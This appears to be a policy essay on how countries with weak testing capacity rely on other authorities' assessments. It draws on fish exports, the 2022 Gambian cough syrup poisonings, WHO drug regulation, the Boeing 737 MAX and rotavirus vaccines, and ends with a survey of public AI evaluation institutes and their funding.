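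In November 1998 the EU put Tanzania on its List I of approved fish exporters but Uganda on the more provisional List II. Both countries catch the same species from Lake Victoria, so the fish alone are unlikely to explain the difference. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of testing capacity, because factories and landing sites also affect hygiene. The hazard was also real, since analysts had detected the insecticide endosulfan in poisoned fish.

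Uganda regained access by reforming its inspections and testing every consignment bound for the EU. A Belgian company, Chemiphar, opened a laboratory in Kampala. It began microbiological tests in 1999 and was preparing to add pesticide tests late that year. Exporters now needed a result for each shipment, so the ban had created the steady demand that testing laboratories in poorer countries often lack. Earlier efforts by aid agencies and the government to upgrade the industry had largely failed, according to a World Bank blog post.

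According to the same post, Uganda's fish exports rose from $39 million before the ban to $88 million in 2002. Better controls can't be credited with the whole increase, since catches, prices and processing capacity may also have changed. But the recovery does show that a poor country can build enough testing capacity for one valuable export within a few years. The quality of that testing is less certain. Ponte found gaps and inconsistencies in the new system, and describes some of the checks as rituals that mainly served to reassure European buyers.

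### Agreements that leave exporters out

Governments also sign mutual recognition agreements, separately from the arrangements between accreditation bodies. In some, each side accepts goods that meet the other's standards. In others, each side keeps its own standards but accepts tests done by the other's bodies, so an Australian body can certify that a machine meets EU rules.

These agreements may contain rules of origin, which limit the benefit to goods made in the participating countries. The EU's agreements with Australia and New Zealand had such rules, while its agreements with the United States and Canada also covered goods imported through a member. Mattoo notes that within the EU, a Brazilian orange admitted to Portugal can be sold in any country, but a Brazilian engineer licensed in Portugal has to qualify again in every other country.

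Restrictive rules can hurt outsiders even when the requirements outsiders face stay the same. Suppose certification costs €10,000 in each of two markets. Before an agreement, every firm pays €20,000 to sell in both. Afterwards, firms inside the agreement pay €10,000, while outsiders still pay €20,000. An outsider that sells 1,000 machines a year then has a disadvantage of €10 per machine.

Chen and Mattoo (2004), in *Regionalism in Standards*, found that agreements with restrictive rules of origin reduced imports from excluded developing countries by 39% and from excluded developed countries by 28%. Without such rules, excluded countries' exports increased, and developing countries gained more. The study covered 42 countries from 1986 to 2001 and identified the relevant agreements industry by industry. It controlled for changes in each exporter's and importer's industries and for lasting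 ties between each pair of countries.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring the cost of proving that a product meets a standard, because an agreement to accept tests leaves the standard itself unchanged. But it measures the cost of being excluded from such an agreement, not the cost of having weak laboratories. Excluded rich countries lost 28% even though they had good laboratories. Weaker testing could account for at most the further 11 percentage points that developing countries lost, and other disadvantages may also explain those.

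Chen and Mattoo also studied harmonisation, in which countries replace their different standards with a common one. They separated importers that already had strict standards (Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands) from those that probably had to raise theirs. The table gives the estimated change in exports from countries outside the region for each additional EU directive:

| Importing country | Excluded developed exporters | Excluded developing exporters |
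|---|---|---|
| Already strict | +57% | +5% |
| Probably had to raise its standard | +27% | −22% |

A common standard lets a firm sell one version of its product across the region, which helps exporters everywhere. The contrast between the rows suggests that stricter requirements outweighed this benefit for developing countries. It is weak evidence about testing, because a stricter standard can require both a better product and proof of compliance that is harder to provide.

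The exact percentages are uncertain. The same model implies that agreements with rules of origin increased trade between their members about tenfold, which the researchers attribute to very low trade beforehand. Governments may also have signed agreements in industries where trade was already growing. "Developing" here means 14 large exporters of manufactured goods outside the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), so the results may not apply to the poorest economies. *Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2008), the later version of the paper, says in its abstract only that harmonisation "may reduce" excluded countries' exports.

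### Does accreditation increase trade?

Few researchers have studied accreditation directly, and the World Bank found only a few studies of its economic effects. Even the research on quality infrastructure as a whole is recent. More than half of the 132 articles in the review mentioned earlier date from 2020 or later, though that review did not count work on single elements such as accreditation.

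One of these, by Blind, Mangelsdorf and Pohlisch (2018), examined certificates for ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. Countries with more certificates traded more, and the association was stronger where the country had also signed an international accreditation agreement. The World Bank says the benefit was especially clear for poorer countries selling to rich ones. This fits the idea that buyers trust a certificate more when they have reason to trust the certifier. Causation could also run the other way, with growing exports leading firms to seek certificates and governments to join the agreements.

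Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha compared trade agreements that harmonise standards with those that use mutual recognition. Both increased trade, but mutual recognition had the larger effect, which the researchers attribute to countries accepting each other's tests and certificates. If they are right, proving that products meet standards is a substantial part of exporters' cost of entering a market. But countries usually accept foreign tests only when they already trust the testers, so the result may not apply to a country whose laboratories are not yet trusted.

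## What happens to safety when a country cannot test what it imports?

Uganda had to satisfy European inspectors before it could export its fish to Europe. But when a country with weak testing imports goods, it may have to trust the exporter and the exporter's government. The Gambia, a West African country, did so in 2022 with a shipment of children's cough and cold syrups, and dozens of children died.

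### The Gambia, June to October 2022

The syrups came from Maiden Pharmaceuticals, a company in the Indian state of Haryana. Four of its products contained the industrial chemicals diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol. *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children* reports that manufacturers sometimes use diethylene glycol because it is cheaper than the proper solvents, glycerin and propylene glycol. The body converts diethylene glycol into an acid that destroys kidney tissue. The same paper counts at least 15 major poisoning outbreaks since 1937, when a contaminated medicine killed 107 people in the United States.

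Maiden had manufacturing licences in India, which the government said it suspended after the deaths, DW reported. A licence allows a company to make a medicine but does not show that anyone independent has tested a particular batch. Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* that exported medicines may face looser rules than those for the home market, and that poor importing countries may lack the staff and money to test them. A bad batch can therefore be exported and imported without being tested.

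The Gambia did have a Medicines Control Agency, and its import records later helped investigators reconstruct what had happened:

| Date in 2022 | Event | Days after import |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June | The contaminated syrups enter the country | 0 |
| 26 July | A kidney specialist alerts the health ministry | 35 |
| 12 August | Hospitals have reported 37 cases and 30 deaths | 52 |
| 23 August | The ministry asks the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for help | 63 |
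| 7 September | The ministry advises against paracetamol syrups | 78 |
| 16 September | The ministry advises against promethazine syrups | 87 |
| 4 October | The ministry suspends imports from Maiden | 105 |
| 5 October | The World Health Organization (WHO) issues a worldwide alert | 106 |

Nobody routinely collected data on kidney injury, so the outbreak was discovered only because a specialist at the country's one teaching hospital noticed an unusual number of children with failing kidneys. Investigators then had to find out what the children had swallowed. All 26 caregivers who could describe a child's medicines mentioned a syrup, but only 14 could name a manufacturer, and eight of those named the same one.

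The ministry first warned about paracetamol because parents had told doctors that the children had taken it. None of the four contaminated products was a paracetamol syrup, according to the list in Chemistry World. One was promethazine, which the ministry warned about nine days later. With a quick laboratory result, the ministry would have known which products to warn about.

Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues (2025) report in *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* that laboratories in Ghana, France and Switzerland found the toxins. They add that The Gambia lacked sophisticated diagnostics and that even routine blood chemistry became available only after the outbreak. But the hospital must have had some access to blood chemistry, since Bastani and colleagues give results for creatinine, a basic measure of kidney function, for 38 of the children.

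### How many deaths did the syrups cause?

The usual figure of 66 counts every death in the outbreak, whether or not anyone could link it to a syrup. Bittaye and colleagues compared 63 of the sick children with 258 children from the same villages who had no kidney injury. Of the 63 sick children, 37 had taken at least one of the four products, compared with 16 of the 258 others. After adjustment for age, other medicines and a few other factors, the odds of kidney injury were 9.7 times as high among children who had taken the products (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 23.1). A second model in the same paper gives an odds ratio of only 1.76, so the evidence that a link exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

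That leaves about 40% of the sick children with no known exposure. Some parents may have forgotten a medicine, and some children probably had kidney failure from other causes that doctors would normally have missed. Bittaye and colleagues attribute at least 60% of the cases to the syrups. The Wire's *Global Experts’ Causality Assessment Confirms Indian Cough Syrups Led to Child Deaths* reports that international experts reviewed 56 cases in detail, attributed 22 deaths to the contaminated medicines, and could not confirm exposure in 34 cases. A Gambian government task force blamed the syrups for 70 deaths, according to an AFP story carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Gambia* (2023).

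India's drug regulator disputed the link. It tested control samples from the batches sent to The Gambia and found no contamination, and in December 2022 its head wrote to WHO that the warning had no scientific basis. The Wire reported that WHO rejected the Indian result and renewed its alert the following month. The two sides may have disagreed because they tested different bottles. Control samples stay at the factory when a batch ships, so they can't show what was in a bottle from a Gambian home. Another laboratory in The Gambia would not necessarily have settled the dispute.

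After the outbreak, health workers went from house to house collecting Maiden's products and all paracetamol, promethazine and cough syrups. The ministry began spot checks in pharmacies. A parliamentary commission recommended banning all of Maiden's products and taking legal action against the company, according to Africanews' *Gambian MPs call for prosecution of Indian producer of suspicious syrups* (2022). Indian authorities shut down Maiden's factory, Michigan Public (2023) reported. WHO has since begun training regulators to detect the two toxins in high-risk ingredients.

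### Countries that had laboratories

A lack of laboratories is probably not the main cause of such deaths, because contaminated children's medicines were also found in other countries, some with much more testing capacity than The Gambia. Bittaye and colleagues list cases in Indonesia, Uzbekistan, Cambodia, Iraq, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Cameroon, all in 2022 or 2023. The medicines or their ingredients came from India and China.

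In Indonesia, more than 200 children died after taking syrups made by local manufacturers. The country has a large pharmaceutical industry and a national regulator with its own laboratories. In 2025, WHO recognised that regulator as one of its listed authorities, a status for agencies that perform at an advanced level. That was three years after the deaths, so it doesn't show how well the system worked at the time, but Indonesia plainly had the means to test a syrup.

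Uzbekistan required tests on imported medicines, but prosecutors told a court in 2023 that the distributors of an Indian cough syrup had paid officials $33,000 to skip them. If that is true, a better laboratory would not have helped, because the syrup would not have been sent there.

*India Mourns as 14 Children Fall Victim to Toxic Cough Syrup* (Tomas, 2025) reports that at least 14 children under five had also died in India by early October 2025 after taking a syrup called Coldrif. *Los jarabes para la tos que han matado 20 niños* (Ensegundos.do, 2026) puts the toll at 20 or more and reports that the government restricted cough syrup sales to authorised pharmacies in June 2026. The regulator had tested the Gambian batches for the same toxins in 2022, so it knew they were a danger and could test for them. *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability* (Goyal and Raju, 2026), an investigation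 of three syrup makers, blames legal loopholes, regulatory failures and delays in holding companies to account.

Bittaye and colleagues recommend that The Gambia encourage local production of essential medicines, but an older case they describe shows that locally made medicines can still be unsafe if imported ingredients aren't tested. In 1995 and 1996, a Haitian manufacturer made paracetamol syrup with untested imported glycerin that was 24% diethylene glycol. Of the 87 children treated in Haiti whose outcome was known, 85 died.

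These cases show that laboratories are not enough, but we can't tell from them how many deaths laboratories prevent, because when a test stops a poisoned batch at the border, there is no outbreak to study. Deaths may also go unnoticed in places with few doctors. Four contaminated syrups killed enough children in The Gambia to alarm a specialist, but a slightly contaminated syrup might have killed too few to alarm one.

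### How common are bad medicines?

WHO calls a medicine substandard if an authorised manufacturer made it but it fails quality standards, and falsified if someone has deliberately misrepresented what it is or where it came from. An estimated one in ten medicines in low- and middle-income countries may be substandard or falsified, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), its annual report for 2025.

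WHO still uses a figure from its 2017 review, which pooled 100 studies covering about 48,000 medicine samples and found that 10.5% had failed a quality test. The data are now about a decade old or more. The studies also used different tests and focused on certain medicines, especially those for malaria and infections.

The choice of where to buy samples can change the result a great deal. Suppose 90% of a country's medicines come from licensed pharmacies, where 5% are bad, and 10% come from street sellers, where 30% are bad. The true rate is

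0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%

Researchers who buy half their samples from each would find that 17.5% fail. If they visited only licensed pharmacies in the capital, they would find that 5% fail. Pooling many such surveys gives a large sample but doesn't remove the bias. The total also mixes very different dangers, since a tablet with slightly too little active ingredient and a bottle of poison each count as one failure.

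WHO also keeps a database of reported incidents. In 2025 it received 1,031 reports covering 3,255 suspect products, and national regulators sent 83% of the reports. WHO warns against using these numbers to estimate how common bad medicines are, because the numbers reflect how well each country detects and reports them. A country that does no testing may appear safe only because it reports no incidents.

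### Maturity levels for regulators

WHO assesses regulators on nine functions, using more than 268 indicators. The functions include approving medicines, inspecting factories, laboratory testing, monitoring side effects and policing the market. *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health* describes the four resulting maturity levels. A level 1 regulator has no formal approach to regulation. A level 2 regulator has some of the necessary elements but mainly reacts to problems. A level 3 regulator has a stable system and performs most core functions effectively, and a level 4 regulator also keeps improving in line with international best practice.

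Progress has been slow. The table covers all 194 WHO member states:

| Date | Level 1 | Level 2 | Levels 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 100 | 44 | 50 |
| November 2020 | 100 | 41 | 53 |
| April 2022 | 98 | 40 | 56 |
| 2024 | 133 for levels 1 and 2 together | | 61 |
| December 2025 | 132 for levels 1 and 2 together | | 62 |

The combined figure of 133 comes from *The World Health Organization Coalition of Interested Parties Network* (Keyter, Sithole and colleagues, 2026). Two more countries have since reached level 3: Kazakhstan, in April 2026 (WHO, 2026), and Mozambique (WHO, *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*). If no country has dropped below level 3, at least 64 countries, about a third of all countries, are now at level 3 or 4.

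Matching the countries that WHO has named to the World Bank's 2023 income groups gives a rough split:

| Income group in 2023 | Member states | At level 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 26 | 3 |
| Lower-middle | 54 | 8 |
| Upper-middle and high | 114 | 53 |

About one in seven lower-income countries has reached level 3, compared with nearly half of other countries. The low-income countries at that level are Ethiopia, Rwanda and Mozambique. Africa has ten level 3 regulators, all in lower-income countries except South Africa's. In WHO's African region, which excludes Egypt, the number rose from two in 2018 to seven by August 2025 (WHO, 2025).

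These counts are approximate. WHO had formally benchmarked only 19 of the 62 countries at level 3 or 4 in December 2025, and it counted the rest because their regulators were already listed authorities or on a transitional list. It has estimated the level of many other countries from older assessments. A level can also apply to vaccines alone. India's level 3 rating covers only vaccines, so it is weak evidence of how well India controls cough syrup.

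### What a laboratory would have changed

A test before sale could have prevented every death the syrups caused, but only if someone had been required to order it and it had checked for the poison in the solvent. A routine test of whether a syrup contains the correct amount of promethazine can miss that poison.

Spot checks alone would have been a weak defence. If the agency had tested one consignment in ten at random, a single poisoned shipment would have had a 90% chance of getting through. Children's syrups are a small category of imports with a well-known risk, so a rule requiring a toxin test for every batch would be more useful and could be affordable. The Gambia could have done this without its own laboratory by sending samples to Ghana before the syrups were sold, as it did after the deaths. It could also have relied on another regulator's assessment, if it had one it could trust.

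Once the syrups were on sale, a local laboratory could have saved time. Seventy days passed between the specialist's warning and the ban on Maiden's products. Hospitals had reported 30 deaths by 12 August, so a test result on that day could have prevented at most 36 of the 66 deaths. It would probably have prevented fewer, because some of those children had already swallowed the syrup, and all 15 patients who received dialysis died.

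Even with a laboratory, noticing that children are falling ill takes doctors who report unusual cases and officials who compare the reports. The Gambia had no routine system for doing this for kidney injury. The gap extends well beyond one country. Of the 3.2 million reports of suspected side effects that WHO's global database received in 2025, 52% came from the Americas and 2.6% from the African region.

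The Gambian government suspended imports, recalled the syrups and sent people to collect them from homes. It could also have told parents to stop using all children's syrups as soon as the specialist raised the alarm, although that would have meant withdrawing useful medicines on suspicion alone. It could keep Maiden's products out of the country's pharmacies, but it had no power over the manufacturer itself. Only India could close the factory, and India's regulator maintained that the syrups were clean.

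## When can one country safely rely on another's tests?

A regulator that can't test a product itself can use another authority's assessment and still make its own decision. Medicines regulators call this reliance. Unlike mutual recognition, it leaves the regulator free to read the evidence and refuse the product. Reliance saves scarce staff time, but a mistake in one authority's assessment can spread to every country that trusts it.

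### How WHO shares its assessments

WHO began assessing vaccines for immunisation programmes in 1987, and its prequalification programme now covers six groups of products, according to a WHO fact sheet. WHO's reviewers examine the manufacturer's dossier of data on the product's ingredients, manufacture and trials, and its inspectors check the factory. In September 2026, WHO announced that it would add more medical devices, including contraceptives and tools for tuberculosis screening (WHO, 2026).

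Each national regulator still has to register a prequalified product before the company can sell it in that country. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* gives two years as a conservative estimate for this. WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* describes a faster route. The manufacturer sends the national regulator the same dossier that WHO approved, declares any differences and gives WHO written permission to share its findings. WHO then gives named officials access to its assessment, inspection and test results through a secure website. The regulator has 90 days to decide and another 30 to communicate its decision. It charges its usual fees and can still refuse to register the product.

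A parallel procedure covers products that a trusted national regulator has already assessed. *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance* (Roldão Santos, 2026) lists 65 countries that had joined by November 2025. They receive the trusted regulator's unredacted assessment and inspection reports, which show the weaknesses reviewers found. An approval alone would show only that the regulator judged the benefits to outweigh the risks. With these reports, a regulator in a hot country can check, for example, whether the company tested the medicine's shelf life at local warehouse temperatures.

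The reports are useful only if they describe the product being offered, so the trusted regulator also validates a summary that the national regulator can compare with the application. For diagnostic tests, *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* lists what must match, including the version, factory, quality system, component suppliers and instructions for use. It also warns that some manufacturers can't meet these criteria because countries require different labels. The rule is a little looser for medicines, and *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* notes that minor differences in local labelling are acceptable. Companies also submit later changes to the product, which regulators aim to decide on within 30 working days.

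The Gambia is one of the 65 countries, but reliance does not protect against a product that no trusted authority has examined, such as the cough syrups that poisoned children there in 2022. Reliance also covers the product and its factory rather than individual shipments, which a regulator may still need to test.

### How much time does reliance save?

WHO (2017) reported a median of 79 days to national registration for prequalified medicines, based on 215 registrations from 2013 to May 2017. Roldão Santos gives yearly medians between 76 and 131 working days from 2021 to 2025 for products that a trusted regulator had assessed, with no steady improvement. The 2025 median was 111 working days, or about five months. These products tend to be new medicines, which take longer to register than generics.

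These are large savings compared with two years, but the comparison probably overstates how much time the procedure saves. Companies choose which products to submit and where, so they may favour the regulators that respond fastest. The time is also counted only from the end of the first assessment. According to GHTC's *New report credits WHO with reforms that accelerate access to health innovations*, prequalification took 17 months on average, or six months when WHO itself could rely on a strict national regulator's review.

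Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection, shows how relying on another regulator's review can reduce a country's own work. After European regulators had assessed the drug, Zambia approved it in 12 working days and Zimbabwe in 18. South Africa received an application in March 2025, while the European review was under way, and approved the drug at the end of October. Zambia approved it a few days later, on 4 November, after doing far less work of its own.

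Fast assessments would be of little use if they were poor. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 prequalified medicines failed quality tests, compared with 29 of 48 others. Part of the gap may be because better manufacturers are more likely to apply for prequalification. But prequalification would still have been a very useful guide for a regulator deciding which products to let in.

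### Which regulators does WHO trust?

WHO used to class drug regulators as "stringent regulatory authorities" largely because they belonged to, or had formal ties to, an international body that harmonises drug rules. It is replacing that category with WHO-Listed Authorities, which have to pass a benchmarking exercise and a performance evaluation. This is a better basis for trust, because belonging to an international body doesn't show how well a regulator works.

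BioSpectrum Asia's *Australia and Indonesia achieve WHO Listed Authority status in medical products regulation* (2025) counts 41 WHO Listed Authorities from 39 countries. No African regulator was on the list in October 2025, according to *Charting a new course*. Each listing covers particular products and tasks. Austria's, for example, names several kinds of medicine and functions such as inspection and safety monitoring (WHO, 2025). A country that wants to rely on a listed regulator's inspections therefore has to check that the listing includes them. The listing of medical device regulators is further behind. WHO published an interim list of 12 eligible authorities in July 2026, according to Eglovitch's *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators* (2026).

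A regulator with a good reputation is also of limited use to other countries if it can't share its reports. WHO's procedure is open to any stringent authority that can share them, but in November 2025 only eight took part: the European Medicines Agency, Australia's regulator and six national regulators in Europe. The US Food and Drug Administration did not take part.

### Pooled review in Africa

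African regulators also pool their reviewers. In East Africa, officials from several countries assess a dossier together, and each country then makes its own decision. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median time for a joint review fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023, while applications rose from 9 to 44. National registration then took a median of seven months, against a target of three. The two medians add up to roughly 470 days, nearly half of it after the scientific work was finished.

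Southern African countries run a similar scheme, which costs $2,768 per joint recommendation. Companies later registered 152 of the 235 products it assessed, or 65%, and they still had to pay each country's fees. A faster review also can't help with a medicine that no company submits. Niyibizi and colleagues cite research that found 28% of essential medicines were unregistered in Kenya, 40% in Uganda and 50% in Tanzania, while most registered products were not essential medicines.

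The African Medicines Agency, an African Union body based in Kigali, aims to do this work for the whole continent. Its treaty took effect in November 2021, and 34 of the Union's 55 members had ratified it by late October 2026 (allAfrica, *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty*, 2026). The agency has operated since October 2025 and inaugurated its technical committees on 26 October 2026 (allAfrica, *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape*, 2026). There are seven committees, covering subjects such as medicines and vaccines, clinical trials, inspections and laboratories (allAfrica, *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation*, 2026). In 2026 the agency's joint reviews and inspections were still at an early or pilot stage (*Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health*).

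A positive opinion from the African agency doesn't bind its members, unlike an EU-wide authorisation. *The African Medicines Agency* (Ismail, Darko and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that began in August 2023, before the agency opened. The organisers shortlisted 24 products and removed three that broke the pilot's terms. By the end of October 2025 they had approved 12 of the remaining 21, rejected two and deferred seven. Approvals took 194 to 208 days. Inspectors carried out 24 inspections, 17 of them on site, of factories in India, Europe, Egypt and the United States.

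Côte d'Ivoire then approved a product within two working days, Tanzania within 10, Ghana within 21 and Zambia within 28. These are selected examples from a paper whose co-authors include the agency's director general, Delese Mimi Darko, but the paper also reports failures. Many regulators went back to full national reviews because nobody had settled what should happen after a positive opinion, for example whether companies had to send samples. Others lacked a national law that allowed them to rely on the result. Darko adds in The New Times' *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (2026) that manufacturers in continental pilots often needed several rounds of rework to complete an application.

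### The Boeing 737 MAX

Most countries that buy airliners don't build them, so their regulators depend heavily on the country that does. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Other authorities accepted its work or, like the EU's, reviewed selected parts of it. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

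A flight-control function called MCAS contributed to both crashes. Boeing had added it because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled with its nose high. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS used one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing first limited each movement to 0.6 degrees but later raised the limit to 2.5.

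The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, as US law allowed. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Ethiopia's regulator relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing. Approvals from dozens of countries rested on much the same work on MCAS, so together they added little independent evidence that it was safe.

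Regulators cannot avoid some dependence on the manufacturer. Drug companies, for instance, run most of the trials that medicines regulators use. But a regulator needs to know enough to challenge the manufacturer's evidence, and the FAA did not know enough about MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, to do so.

After the Lion Air crash in October 2018, FAA staff estimated that the Boeing 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The estimate became public at a congressional hearing in December 2019. A foreign regulator that had seen it a year earlier might have grounded the aircraft before the second crash in March 2019.

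Once that crash had happened, other countries stopped waiting for the FAA:

| Date in March 2019 | Response to the Ethiopian crash |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China's regulator grounds the aircraft, and Indonesia's follows. Ethiopian Airlines announces that it has grounded its own. The FAA tells other regulators that the aircraft is airworthy. |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom, the EU and India are among those that ground it or close their airspace to it. |
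| 13 March | Canada grounds it, followed by the United States. |

Two new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off within five months. The FAA argued that it had no data to justify a grounding until satellite tracking linked the two flights. The other regulators knew even less about the cause, but they were right to act on incomplete evidence because waiting could have led to another crash. To act, they needed only the legal power to stop flights and the willingness to disagree with the FAA.

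The EU's regulator then insisted on its own review and flight tests, and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA did. Few poor countries could do such a review themselves, but any of them could wait for a second authority to finish one.

### A rotavirus vaccine in different countries

In the Boeing case the first assessment was poor. A sound assessment can also mislead if people use the product in different conditions, as happened with vaccines against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in young children. Trials measure a vaccine's efficacy as

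efficacy = 1 − (rate of illness in vaccinated children / rate in unvaccinated children)

Bergman, Henschke and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccines for preventing rotavirus diarrhoea*, pooled the randomised trials of Rotarix, an oral vaccine. Its efficacy against severe rotavirus diarrhoea depended heavily on where the children lived:

| Mortality in the country | Efficacy in the first year | Efficacy over two years |
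|---|---|---|
| Low | 93% | 90% |
| Medium | 79% | 77% |
| High | 58% | 35% |

In the first year, vaccinated children in low-mortality countries still had 7% of the severe rotavirus cases expected without the vaccine, compared with 42% in high-mortality countries. Differences between trials don't fully explain this gap, because efficacy also varied within a single trial. *Effect of Human Rotavirus Vaccine on Severe Diarrhea in African Infants* (Madhi, Cunliffe et al., 2010) reported an efficacy of 77% in South Africa and 49% in Malawi.

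Researchers have several explanations, including malnutrition, other gut infections, antibodies from the mother and interference from oral polio vaccine given at the same time. None accounts for the whole difference. A laboratory test of the vaccine would not have revealed the difference, because the doses were the same.

Despite its lower efficacy, the vaccine was still a good choice for Malawi. Severe rotavirus diarrhoea was so much more common there that the vaccine prevented 6.7 cases a year per 100 vaccinated infants, compared with 4.2 in South Africa. A Malawian regulator that relied on European trials would have been right to approve the vaccine but would have badly overestimated how well it protected each child. With a more dangerous or less effective product, the same error could have led the regulator to approve something it should have rejected.

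WHO first recommended rotavirus vaccination only in Europe and the Americas. It extended the recommendation worldwide in 2009, once it had results from poorer countries. This caution did harm, because the children who waited were the most likely to die of the disease. Local trials make most sense when there is a specific reason to expect a different result. There was one here, because earlier oral vaccines had worked less well in poor countries, as the rotavirus vaccine later did.

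Regulators can reduce the problem by involving the countries where a product will be used early in the review. *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* describes a European procedure for medicines intended for use outside the EU, in which WHO and regulators from the target countries contribute their knowledge of local disease. Lenacapavir went through this procedure before Zambia and Zimbabwe made their decisions.

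### Five conditions for sound reliance

Together, these cases suggest five conditions under which a country can safely rely on another's assessment:

1. The product is the same. Its version, components and place of manufacture match what the first authority assessed, and the supplier reports later changes.
2. The first assessor is independent. It understands the product well enough to challenge the manufacturer's evidence, and it can reject the product.
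3. The relying authority can see the evidence as well as the verdict. This includes the test methods, the results and any weaknesses that the assessor found.
4. The conditions of use are similar. Where users, surroundings or supporting services differ in ways that could change the result, the authority has local evidence or limits how people may use the product.
5. Someone monitors the product locally after approval. Users can report problems, and an authority has the power to restrict or withdraw the product even if the first assessor disagrees.

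None of these conditions requires a full testing laboratory, but together they require staff who can read the assessment, recognise relevant local differences and follow up reports of harm. A regulator with only a few such people can still compensate when a condition is only partly met. If it doubts the assessor's independence, it can wait for a second assessment from a country with less at stake. If local circumstances differ, it can approve the product for a small group first and watch the results. A missing assessment report is harder to work around, because the regulator can't tell which of the other conditions are unmet.

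## Who can evaluate AI models today?

A regulator that wants to rely on a foreign assessment has far fewer assessors to choose from for AI models than for medicines, which are assessed by WHO and dozens of listed authorities. AI safety institutes do most of the public testing of AI models, and ten public bodies share methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Some companies and non-profits also test models. Certifiers inspect how firms manage AI rather than testing what the AI does.

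### Ten members or eleven?

Sources disagree about the size of the network, probably because its membership changed in the first few months. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, counts ten countries and the European Union at the Seoul summit of May 2024, which makes eleven. Germany and Italy were among them, although neither had announced an institute. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* dates the network to November 2024 and lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy were no longer on the list and Kenya had joined it:

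11 − 2 + 1 = 10

In July 2026, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute, listed the same ten members: nine countries and the EU. If every EU state is counted, the members represent 35 countries, of which Kenya is the only lower-income one.

The members removed "safety" from the network's name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, and the United Kingdom became coordinator. They finished their guidance on benchmarks at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. Several institutes also published their own advice. Singapore's institute explained how to test a whole AI system, not only the model inside it. France's advised evaluators short of time, staff and computing power to first settle which decision the result will inform, then start with light tests. A small institute in a poor country could use that advice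 if it is able to run tests.

### Money, staff and legal powers

The United States has most of the leading AI companies but a small public evaluator. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. That implies roughly $80 million a year for Britain. For other members, Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* gives figures from around the time they started:

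| Member | Early funding | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £100 million | The institute, up to 2030 |
| Canada | C$50 million | An institute opened in November 2024 |
| Singapore | $50 million (probably Singapore dollars) | A research centre that later became the institute |
| EU | €46.5 million | Setting up the AI Office, which also enforces the law |
| United States | $10 million | The institute |

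These amounts are a poor basis for ranking the institutes because they cover different periods and different jobs, and they are out of date. Britain's £100 million, spread evenly over seven years, would be about £14 million a year, far less than the Associated Press comparison implies for 2026. The American figure has not changed since the start.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Britain's AISI has roughly 100 employees, while AISI claims more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. The newspaper may have reported the technical figure as the total. According to the same article, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Japan's institute saves money by borrowing many of its staff part-time from companies, where they keep their jobs. They bring current expertise, but some may have a stake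 in the test results.

The American centre has problems that a larger budget would not solve. It has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

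The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations. Senator Ted Budd asked it on 30 June to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and by August other members of Congress were asking about the lack of publications. Regulators outside the United States can't check or use evaluations they aren't allowed to read. Some public testing continues through an unseen-data programme at NIST, the centre's parent institute, which Kelley reported in July (*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026).

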